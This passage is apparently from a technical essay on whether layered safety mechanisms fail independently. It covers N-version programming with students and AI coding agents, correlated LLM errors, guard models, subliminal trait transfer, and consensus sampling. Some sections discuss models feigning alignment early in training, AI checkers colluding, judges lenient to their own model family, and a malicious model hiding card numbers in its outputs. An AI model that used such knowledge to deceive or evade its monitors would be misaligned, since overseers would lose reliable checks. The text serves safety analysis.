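About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. Four student programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the students had to use a comparison function of limited precision, so borderline cases gave different results. Other students, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, tested for an angle of 0° but forgot 180°. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of the cases where the second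 did. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug.

### Objections from UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had proposed N-version programming with Liming Chen, objected to the experiment, as did three of his former students. They argued that a rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that the study had measured only "casual" programming by students. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that UCLA's own experiments had either produced less reliable programs or not reported failure rates. They found no sign that UCLA's latest study had tested for independence. That study's specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

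The best evidence on this point came from a NASA-led project in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs by a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics, John Kelly, took part. The researchers ran the programs on 921,000 inputs and again found that the programs did not fail independently. A more careful process may reduce shared faults, but the critics had no experiment in which it removed them.

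Mark Joseph, one of the former students, also objected that a voting system gives a wrong result only if most of its programs make similar errors. If they produce different wrong answers, the voter finds no majority and can withhold the output. Knight and Leveson replied that a system has failed if it gives no answer when one is required. Otherwise, a program that always aborted would count as perfectly reliable.

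Who is right depends on the machine. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper describes Swedish railway signals controlled by two programs. The lights turn red whenever the programs disagree, so two different wrong answers cause only a delay. In an aircraft that needs a steering command every fraction of a second, two different wrong answers are as bad as two identical ones.

### One good program or three ordinary ones

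Voting can still reduce failures when programs do not fail independently. In Knight and Leveson's data, a single program failed an average of 698 times per million tests, while a majority vote among three failed 37 times, a 19-fold improvement. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold.

Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that even the smaller gain can justify the cost. A company can spend its money on three ordinary programs or one very good one. If spending it all on one program would make that program ten times more reliable, then voting among three is the better purchase if it gives a 19-fold gain, but not if it gives a fourfold gain. Hatton concluded that several diverse programs are significantly better than even the best single program, especially where failure is expensive.

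Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, questioned this argument's premise that voting helps more as the individual programs improve. To imitate a better development process, they removed the worst of Knight and Leveson's programs one at a time. The gain from voting fell from 19-fold to sevenfold after four removals, then rose to 59-fold after ten, which broadly supports Hatton. The NASA programs, tested under six conditions, some with simulated sensor failures, showed the opposite trend. The gain was 64-fold in a condition where single programs failed 6,387 times in a million, but only twofold where they failed 38 times. Littlewood and colleagues concede that neither experiment was designed for this question, and conclude that nobody can tell in advance which trend a new project will follow.

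In 2001, Lui Sha reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Hatton. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Sha accounted for limited development time and found that one reliable program almost always beats three programs whose outputs are put to a vote.

Neither side's argument can support the failure rates that aviation requires. The US aviation regulator expects critical aircraft systems to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such rates. Even if a 19-fold gain carried over to another project, each program would still have to fail no more than about once in 50 million hours to meet the regulator's limit.

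### Forty-eight programs by AI coding agents

AI has made additional programs easier to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. They used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) running 23 models in total. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, which gave 69 combinations of model and language. The agents received the original specification word for word, 15 worked examples and the comparison function, but no suggested algorithm.

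Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 random tests and entered the main experiment. Twelve of the others never delivered the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on a million new inputs. Twenty-seven never failed, but the other 21 mostly failed together:

| Language | Programs | Joint failures predicted by independence | Joint failures observed |
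|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The first row makes the programs look less dependent than they are. One Python program failed 10,469 times, more than all the others combined, and a program that fails so often will fail together with others by chance. That program accounts for about 85 of the 115 predicted joint failures. In Pascal, where no program failed that often, joint failures were 155 times as common as predicted.

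When programs written in different languages failed, they often failed on the same inputs. The researchers compared all 761 pairs of programs in different languages, but could calculate a correlation for only 146, because in the rest at least one program never failed. In 81 of those 146 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Pairs from different agent systems did little better, with identical failures in 87 of 158 pairs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same system.

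### The wrong circle

Most of these failures have the same cause. Several of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. For two of these conditions, many of the AI-written programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

The two circles are the same if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90°, but in a flat triangle they can be very different. For example, suppose the points are (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three, because the first two lie on its edge and the third is only 1 away from the centre. The circle through all three has its centre at (5, −12) and a radius of 13. If the specified radius is 8, the points fit, but a program with this error reports that they do not.

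The error is easy to miss in testing. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the failures to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for a smaller group of faults involving angles. The specification doesn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare, and the choice matters when the comparison has limited precision, much as it did for the students who compared cosines. The circle error, however, was a plausible geometrical mistake by the agents. Whether three points fit inside a circle has only one right answer, so rewriting an ambiguous sentence would not have prevented the error.

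The 11 admitted programs from Codex were free of the error and failed on no inputs. The results imply that 18 of the 37 admitted programs from the other four systems failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no other inputs.

### Voting among the AI-written programs

Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for each of the 17,296 possible triples of the 48 programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a triple, and 11,844 triples never failed. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

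The mean hides how the failures are distributed. A triple gives a wrong answer on all 419 inputs if at least two of its members belong to the group of 18, and 5,406 triples do. Another 46 triples contain two programs that share a different error and fail together on 10 inputs. Those two kinds of triple account for the whole average:

(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99

An engineer who picks three programs at random therefore has a 68% chance of a system that never fails in the test, compared with 56% for a single program, and a 31% chance of one that fails 419 times. Most of the drop in the mean number of failures comes from outvoting the one very bad Python program. Without that program, single programs would average about 173 failures. If all the failures had been independent, the average triple would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

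Voting removed the errors that only one program made, but not the circle error, which 18 of the 48 programs shared. Adding more programs from the same pool would not reliably help, since that share is large enough to win many votes. It might be better to use the programs to find inputs on which they disagree and have a person work out the correct answer. The other 30 programs were right on the 419 inputs, so a comparison would have exposed the circle error before anyone deployed the software.

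The experiment covers only one small problem. The researchers generated only one program for each combination, so another run could produce a different group of faulty programs.

### How much of the possible gain voting achieves

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covered far more problems. Twelve models attempted 224 programming-contest problems in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust, with three prompt styles and five attempts per combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and ran the rest on about 30 more tests per problem, roughly two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

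Their main measure compares the gain from voting with the gain that independent failures would have given:

effectiveness = actual gain / gain expected under independence

Suppose a problem has ten tests, and each of three programs fails one of them. No program is fully correct. If failures were independent, each program would pass any given test with probability 0.9, and at least two of the three would pass it with probability

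0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

The vote would be right on all ten tests with probability 0.972¹⁰, or about 0.75. So if the programs failed independently, voting would produce about 75 fully correct systems from 100 such triples. If it produces only 33, because the programs in the other triples often fail the same test, its effectiveness is 33/75 = 0.44.

This is close to what the researchers found:

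| How the programs were chosen | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from one model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in one language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In at least two languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from one style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From at least two styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Mixing models helped most, and each of the twelve models gained more from voting with other models than with copies of itself. Changing the prompt, even to request an unconventional solution, made little difference. The best pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five.

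A group of programs can score high on this measure and still be unreliable, because the measure compares the group only with its own members. Overall, the proportion of fully correct results rose from 0.88 for single programs to 0.91 for votes among five. The strongest pair of models reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. No combination beat the best single model, which supports Sha's position more than Hatton's. An engineer who knows which model is best for a task should use it, though this may be hard to know for a new task.

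Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw, which was using a grid's overall dimensions when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. The researchers say this gives an "illusion of diversity". That seems too harsh for voting, which helps whenever programs fail on different inputs, whatever the reason. The warning applies better to inputs outside the test set, where the shared flaw might make these programs fail together.

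The programs' failures were also more strongly correlated on edge cases than on ordinary inputs. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's theory that some inputs are hard for everyone, and it is a problem for safety software, which matters most in unusual situations. However, the study did not include the largest models available at the time. The stronger models it tested made fewer errors, and their errors had less in common with those of other models.

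### Catching another program's error

In these experiments, every program does the same job and most of them have to get it right, whereas a safety filter only has to recognise that the network's command is dangerous. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, call the first arrangement symmetric and the second asymmetric. They observe that researchers have studied symmetric systems, which use voting, much more, although asymmetric systems, which pair a main program with a checker, are far more common in practice.

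Part of the difference is the number of failures needed to cause harm. Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that nuclear plants commonly have protection channels like those at Sizewell B, each of which can trigger a safe shutdown by itself. Suppose three AI-written programs worked under a similar rule, so that the system was safe whenever at least one was right. On the shared 419 inputs, only triples drawn entirely from the group of 18 programs would fail. There are 816 of those, or about 5% of all triples, compared with the 31% that fail on these inputs under voting. The voting results therefore overstate the danger for such a system.

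For a checker, the important figure is its coverage, the probability that it raises an alarm when the main program has failed:

P(undetected failure) = P(main program fails) × (1 − coverage)

This formula does not assume independence, but it is easy to put the wrong number into it, such as the checker's accuracy on all inputs. The Irvine program mentioned earlier was right on 99.9% of all inputs. If it checked the Virginia program by comparing outputs, it would be certain to catch only the 1,972 of 2,297 failures on which it was itself right, a coverage of 86%. It would catch the others only if the two wrong outputs differed. Two AI-written programs with the circle error would probably catch none of each other's mistakes, because both would give the same wrong answer to a yes-or-no question.

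A checker can do better if its task is different from the main program's. To check a square root, a program can multiply the result by itself, which involves none of the steps that produced it. Popov and Strigini call a checker complete if its specification requires it to detect every error without false alarms. Many checkers are only partial. In one of their examples, the main program is supposed to calculate sin(*x*) to within 5% for *x* between 0 and 2, and the checker rejects results that are above 1 or clearly larger than *x*. If the program returns 0.5 for *x* = 1.5, where the right answer is 0.997, even a bug-free checker accepts the result, because its specification doesn't require it to detect that error.

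Engineers tend to trust checkers because they are simple and do something different from the program they check. Popov and Strigini agree that these are good reasons to use a checker, but not that they justify assuming a particular coverage or assuming that the checker and the program fail independently. Coverage depends on the program too, because the program determines which outputs the checker receives. If retraining a controller changes the mistakes it makes, a coverage measured beforehand may be wrong. The safety proofs for filters avoid this problem because they apply to every possible command, as long as their assumptions hold.

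A formal proof would also have exposed the circle error. The requirement is simply that three points fit if some point lies no farther than the given radius from each of them. A program that used the wrong circle would fail this requirement for some inputs. But a proof would not help if the AI also wrote the requirement and put the same wrong circle in it. A proof that assumed exact arithmetic would not settle the angle problem either, because both readings are equivalent until the computer rounds.

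Nogueira and colleagues leave recovery blocks, a design closer to a safety layer, to future work. In this design, a test checks one program's result, and an alternative program takes over if the result fails. An informative experiment would have AI models write controllers and filters from separate specifications, then run them together in a simulator and count the dangerous commands that the filters let through. The specifications would need different authors. In an earlier experiment at UCLA, programmers worked from three specifications in different languages, but Knight and Leveson point out that one person had written all three, so only the notation was independent.

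## Evidence on safety layers that are themselves trained models

A safety layer that engineers describe as untrained may still get its measurements, predictions or rules from a trained AI model. If the controller depends on the same model or a closely related one, the two share a hidden source, much as all three UCLA specifications were written by the same person.

### Trained parts in untrained layers

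The safety filter in the braking example is a short formula that compares a stopping distance with a measured gap. Radar measures the gap directly, but with a camera, a neural network usually has to estimate the distance to a pedestrian from the image. The formula is still untrained and provable, but the filter can be no more reliable than the network. If the controller relies on the same network, both layers fail when it misses a pedestrian, just as they would with a faulty shared radar, and testing the formula would not reveal the problem.

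A safety layer's predictions can also come from a trained model. A reachability check needs a model of how the machine moves and how its surroundings react. Engineers can write such a model for a car on an empty road, but for crowded scenes some now use a world model, which learns from recordings to predict the effects of actions. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe world models that serve as safety checkers while a robot runs in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*. They warn of a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. The safety theorems assume an accurate model, and the evidence that a learned model is accurate is only as good as its training data and tests.

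A language model can also write the rules that a shield enforces. Suppose a delivery robot's shield has forty such rules. They never change while the robot runs, and an engineer can check each one, but a missing rule is hard to notice. If the same language model also scored the robot's behaviour during training, it may never have penalised the danger that its rules leave out. The controller and the shield would then both miss that danger, much as 18 of the AI-written anti-missile programs shared one geometrical error.

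To find such dependencies, engineers have to record which model produced each number a layer reads and each rule it applies, and what that model descends from. This is easier for layers that are openly trained, such as guard models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) identifies four public guard models. MD-Judge descends from Mistral, ShieldGemma from Google's Gemma, and Aegis and Llama Guard from Meta's Llama models. An engineer who put Aegis and Llama Guard around a Llama-based assistant would have three models from the same family.

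### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. For 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options. For 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

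Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of mistaken answers and the other two attract 15% each, two unrelated models agree with probability 0.7² + 2 × 0.15² = 0.535 when both are wrong. The 60% agreement therefore doesn't prove that the models copied their errors from a common source. But safety depends on whether the second model catches the first one's mistakes, so an error they both make is just as dangerous if they reach it independently as if they inherited it.

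Models with common ancestry were more likely to make the same errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a base architecture raised agreement on errors by about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company raised it by about 7. On Helm, coming from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy had a much larger effect. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same answer on 60% of the questions both got wrong, compared with about 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate. Company names also don't reliably show ancestry. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

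Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each give the right answer to 90% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated and evenly spread over the wrong options, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 / 3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 86%, their similarity is 0.25.

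The trend may depend on the task. In the programming contests that Nogueira and colleagues studied, the stronger models' errors had less in common with those of other models. Picking a tempting wrong answer to a multiple-choice question is different from writing a program that fails a particular test, and neither task is much like driving a car.

When Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, all nine judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test. A monitor with this bias would be most lenient towards a controller from its own family.

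Adding more judges helps little if their errors are correlated. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which gives

effective votes = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

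With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority was right on 72.0% of items and the best single judge on 71.8%. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. The panel also included older models such as GPT-4o. Still, in a different test where the judges compared pairs of answers, the effective number of votes was again about two.

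### When two checkers both accept a false claim

Correlation alone doesn't determine how often two checkers fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both accept a false claim) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

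The first term is the product for independent failures, and the second is the extra risk from shared errors. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false statements. They read each model's verdict from its text output and from probes, which are simple classifiers used to find signs of truth in the network's internal activity.

Choosing the two models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with the other. But joint acceptance of false claims barely changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second.

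The formula explains why the benefit is small. Suppose both checkers accept 20% of false claims:

| Error rate of each checker | Correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 15% | 0.36 | 6.8% |

Reducing each checker's error rate by a quarter helps more than the whole reduction in correlation. In the real data, some cross-family pairs also contained less accurate models, which cancelled part of the gain. Gorbett and colleagues then removed the two families that had only one model each. For one probe, joint acceptance was then 8.4% within and across families. For the other, a gain of about one percentage point remained.

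The formula also shows that a pair of models can become safer even as their mistakes become more similar. If each model's error rate falls from 30% to 10% while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability that both err falls from 15.3% to 5.5%. However, assuming independence would then underestimate that probability by a factor of 5.5, up from 1.7.

The rate of joint acceptance varied from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so engineers should measure the pair they plan to use rather than rely on model family names. Measuring normally requires knowing the right answers, but Gorbett and colleagues found that asking about opposite statements partly avoids this. A checker that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. If two checkers each accept both statements, they share an error.

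This test detects only contradictions. If both checkers accept "larger" and reject "smaller", they are consistently wrong, but their verdicts alone don't reveal the error. Suppose two checkers both accept the false statement in 10 out of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The test reveals 6 shared errors and misses 4. On three of the datasets, it revealed only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors. In a car, two perception networks would make a consistent error if both reported a blocked road as clear and also reported no obstacle.

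The probes made fewer joint errors than the text outputs, 9.1% compared with 13.3% when the researchers matched their rates of "true" answers. The whole gain came from better accuracy, since the probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs. A monitor that reads a network's internal activity is therefore not automatically a more independent layer than one that reads its output. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) measured seven safeguards for language models, four of which depended on a trained network, and concluded that the safeguards were not independent either.

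### Traits that pass through training data

AI models now write, filter and label much of the data that other models learn from, which is another way for layers to become alike. This can happen even when the data looks innocent. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student often came to name the owl as its favourite animal. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends this experiment.

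Cloud and colleagues saw the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when they started from different random weights. They attribute this to the student beginning with nearly the same weights as the teacher, so the adjustments that help it reproduce the teacher's lists also move it towards the teacher's other behaviours.

Later studies differ on when this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a form of training that uses less compute by adjusting a small add-on instead of the whole network. Feng and colleagues reject that conclusion. They trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favoured cats. A student whose whole network they retrained named the cat 3% of the time, while a student with the smallest add-on did so 87% of the time. But students with larger add-ons also picked up the trait when the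 researchers gave them more data or penalised large changes to the network. In these experiments, limiting changes to the network let more of the trait through, although engineers might expect such limits to keep unwanted traits out.

The importance of a common base is also in dispute. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen model families in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, but it was usually weak. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers:

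| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

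The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the teacher's animal. Using a different base model greatly reduces the transfer but does not rule it out.

This protection disappeared in another common method, in which the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Transfer was not consistently stronger between models with the same base. This is easier to explain than transfer through numbers, because the probabilities also cover the animal words. When Tang and colleagues removed those words from the training signal, transfer fell sharply, and almost none remained from one Pythia model to a larger one.

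These experiments mostly concern a fondness for animals, and none of them tests a vehicle controller and its monitor. They show that a model's training lineage includes the source of its data as well as its base model. If the controller's base model generates the monitor's training examples, an engineer can't assume that deleting every dangerous-looking example makes the monitor independent. Building the monitor on a different base model and training it on real measurements would be a sensible precaution, though no one has measured how much this helps in a physical machine.

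### Seven alignment techniques and seven failure modes

Alignment techniques try to make an AI system behave as people intend. Developers can apply several to one model and treat each as a layer of protection, but the layers then share that model. Dung and Mai, whose ten-layer example showed how much depends on independence, asked which conditions would defeat each of seven techniques:

- RLHF rewards answers that people prefer.
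- RLAIF replaces some or all of those people with an AI judge.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds and alters internal patterns linked to traits such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task among AI systems, and the next system learns from the combined result.

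The table of failure modes in the version published in July 2026 comes to this, where × means that the technique is vulnerable, – that it is not, and ? that the answer is unclear:

| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Harmful narrow training | Evaluation is hard | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | – | × | × | – | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
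| Weak-to-strong | – | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | – | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | – | – | × | – | – | – | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | – | ? | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | × | – | – | – | – | – | × |

"Early deception" means a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned. "Collusion" means AI systems cooperate when they should be checking each other. "Harmful narrow training" means a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start to behave badly in general. "Evaluation is hard" means judging an answer is about as difficult as producing it.

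According to the table, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training have every weakness of RLHF, plus collusion, so neither is a reliable backup in any of the conditions that threaten RLHF. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they certainly share is bad generalisation.

Dung and Mai's table and text are inconsistent about iterated amplification. In the table, deception and collusion are not failure modes for it, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both, because AI systems work on different parts of the task. This affects their recommendations, because they call iterated amplification and Scientist AI promising for having the fewest failure modes. Iterated amplification has two in the table, as many as representation engineering, but up to four going by the text, which would also mean that it shares deception with RLHF and collusion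 with debate. The mismatch for Scientist AI is smaller. They count capability jumps as a failure mode in the text but put a question mark in the table.

Dung and Mai describe the analysis as exploratory and uncertain. Each cross marks their judgement that a condition carries a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 1% or 90%. Two crosses in one column therefore don't show how often both techniques would fail together, which the correlation studies try to measure. The table also leaves out monitors and other protections that act after training. It is most useful for choosing which combinations to test, and debate with representation engineering is an obvious candidate.

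### Consensus sampling

Inspecting a model's outputs has limits too. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some language models, no efficient filter outside the model can reliably block harmful content. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares how likely several models are to produce the same output. Among methods for AI models, this is the closest formal counterpart to a key combiner.

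The designer has *k* models and assumes that at least *s* of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm needs to be able to look up the probability that each model assigns to any output. It then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the *k* models at random and let it produce an output.
2. Look up the probability that each of the *k* models gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
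4. If the output is rejected, start again. After *R* rejections, abstain, which means returning nothing.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10 to an ordinary output, the two smallest average 0.085 and all three average 0.09, so the algorithm accepts the output about 94% of the time (0.085/0.09). If a malicious model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a dangerous output and the other two assign 0.0001 each, the averages are 0.0001 and about 0.3, so the algorithm accepts that output about once in 3,000 times.

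Whatever the other models do,

P(unsafe output) ≤ R × (average risk of the safest *s* models)

where a model's risk is its probability of producing something unsafe. The proof is short. In any round, the chance of producing and accepting a particular output is exactly the average of its *s* smallest probabilities. That is never more than its average probability under the *s* safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs gives the average risk of those models, and there are at most *R* rounds.

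If the two safest models have risks of 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁶ and R is 10, the bound is 10 × 2 × 10⁻⁶ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, even if the third model's outputs are always unsafe. Picking a model at random would give an unsafe output at least a third of the time. The algorithm does not need a definition of "unsafe", because the bound holds for every possible set of outputs.

The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes abstains. If each round returns an output with probability Z, the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ after R rounds. Z depends on overlap, the extent to which the safe models give the same outputs similar probabilities. Overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output. With two safe models out of three and an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time with 10 rounds and 0.5% of the time with 50.

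Kalai and colleagues also prove that, however large *R* is, the risk is at most 1/Z times the average risk of the safest models. In the example, this keeps the bound at 2 × 10⁻⁵ even with 50 rounds. The main difficulty is that two good language models can word an answer in thousands of ways, and their overlap can shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. If Z were one in a million, the algorithm would need about a million rounds to answer most of the time, and the bound would exceed 1, so it would guarantee nothing.

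In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a made-up credit card number in each picture it made. Consensus sampling never returned such a picture. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four. But the two safe sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely. With separately trained models, consensus sampling would probably abstain more often.

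*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often and that malicious models can weaken it by colluding. Collusion can't break the bound, which covers any behaviour by the unsafe models, but it can make the algorithm reject more good outputs. The paper proposes a version that always answers, by returning one of the rejected outputs after *R* failures. The risk bound for this version has an extra term for these forced answers, with a weight of (1 − Z)ᴿ. If Z is 0.001 and *R* is 10, that weight is 99%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Like the silent fallback from QKD to PQC, this change keeps the service running by giving up the protection when it is most needed.

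With *s* = 1, the guarantee depends only on the single safest model, much like the theorem that a key combiner needs only one sound source. A single malicious model can then make the algorithm abstain every time, just as an attacker on the fibre can stop QKD. With *s* = 2, the designer needs two safe models, and the algorithm works best if they agree on good outputs and never on bad ones. A common lineage may increase both kinds of agreement. If both models make the same dangerous mistake, the algorithm treats their agreement as a sign of safety. The bound still holds, but it is weak because the average risk in it is high.

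Consensus sampling might suit a controller that chooses between a few actions, such as continuing, slowing down and stopping, because overlap between models is much easier to get there than in long texts. If it abstained, a backup that isn't a trained model could take over. However, the guarantee covers only one decision at a time. A controller that decides ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵ on the risk per decision adds up to 0.72 per hour. To guarantee fewer than one unsafe decision in a billion hours with the same tenfold factor, the safe models' average risk would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per decision, which no feasible amount of testing could confirm.

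## What breaks and attacks on deployed cryptography show

Cryptographers can't measure the chance that a mathematical problem will turn out to be easy. They do have a public record of schemes that experts trusted and then broke, and of attacks on equipment already on sale. In some of these cases a second layer kept the data safe, and in others both layers depended on the same part.

### SIKE and Rainbow

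NIST chose its post-quantum standards in a public competition, in which cryptographers tried to break each other's designs. Fifteen designs reached the third round, and in 2022 researchers broke two of them using ordinary computers.

The first was Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005 and one of the round's seven finalists. In *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, Ward Beullens recovered private keys for its lowest security level in an average of 53 hours.

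The second was SIKE, a KEM that used maps between elliptic curves. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. A few weeks later Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a private key in about an hour on a single processor core. At SIKE's highest security level the attack took about 21 hours, so longer keys gave little protection. Every SIKE public key included extra points that the other side needed for its calculation, and the attack used a theorem from 1997 to recover the private key from those points.

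In 2019 Google tested SIKE on real traffic in the Chrome browser, together with X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve version of Diffie–Hellman. Google's *Why Hybrid Deployments Are Key to Secure PQC Migration* confirms that X25519 still protected all the data from that experiment after SIKE was broken. Without X25519, anyone who had recorded a session could have decrypted it in about an hour.

This is the clearest known success for hybrid key exchange, but it was partial. X25519 doesn't resist quantum computers, so the recorded sessions lost the extra protection SIKE was meant to provide.

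The attack on Rainbow lets an attacker forge signatures, so a hybrid key exchange would not have helped against it. The equivalent protection is to sign each message with two schemes and accept it only if both signatures are valid, which Google recommends for hybrid signatures.

### Hybrid key exchange on the web

The successor to these experiments combines X25519 with ML-KEM. The major browsers, content-delivery networks and the OpenSSL library now ship it by default, according to the survey by Alotaibi and colleagues, and the internet's standards body published specifications for it in 2026. Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, reported in October 2025 that more than half of its human visitors' traffic already used post-quantum key exchange. The second layer adds little data, since X25519 adds 32 bytes to ML-KEM's 1,088-byte ciphertext.

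Most of these connections have two layers for secrecy but only one for authentication. The server proves its identity with a certificate, which usually carries a single classical signature. An attacker who could forge that signature during the connection could pose as the server and read everything, even if X25519 and ML-KEM were both secure.

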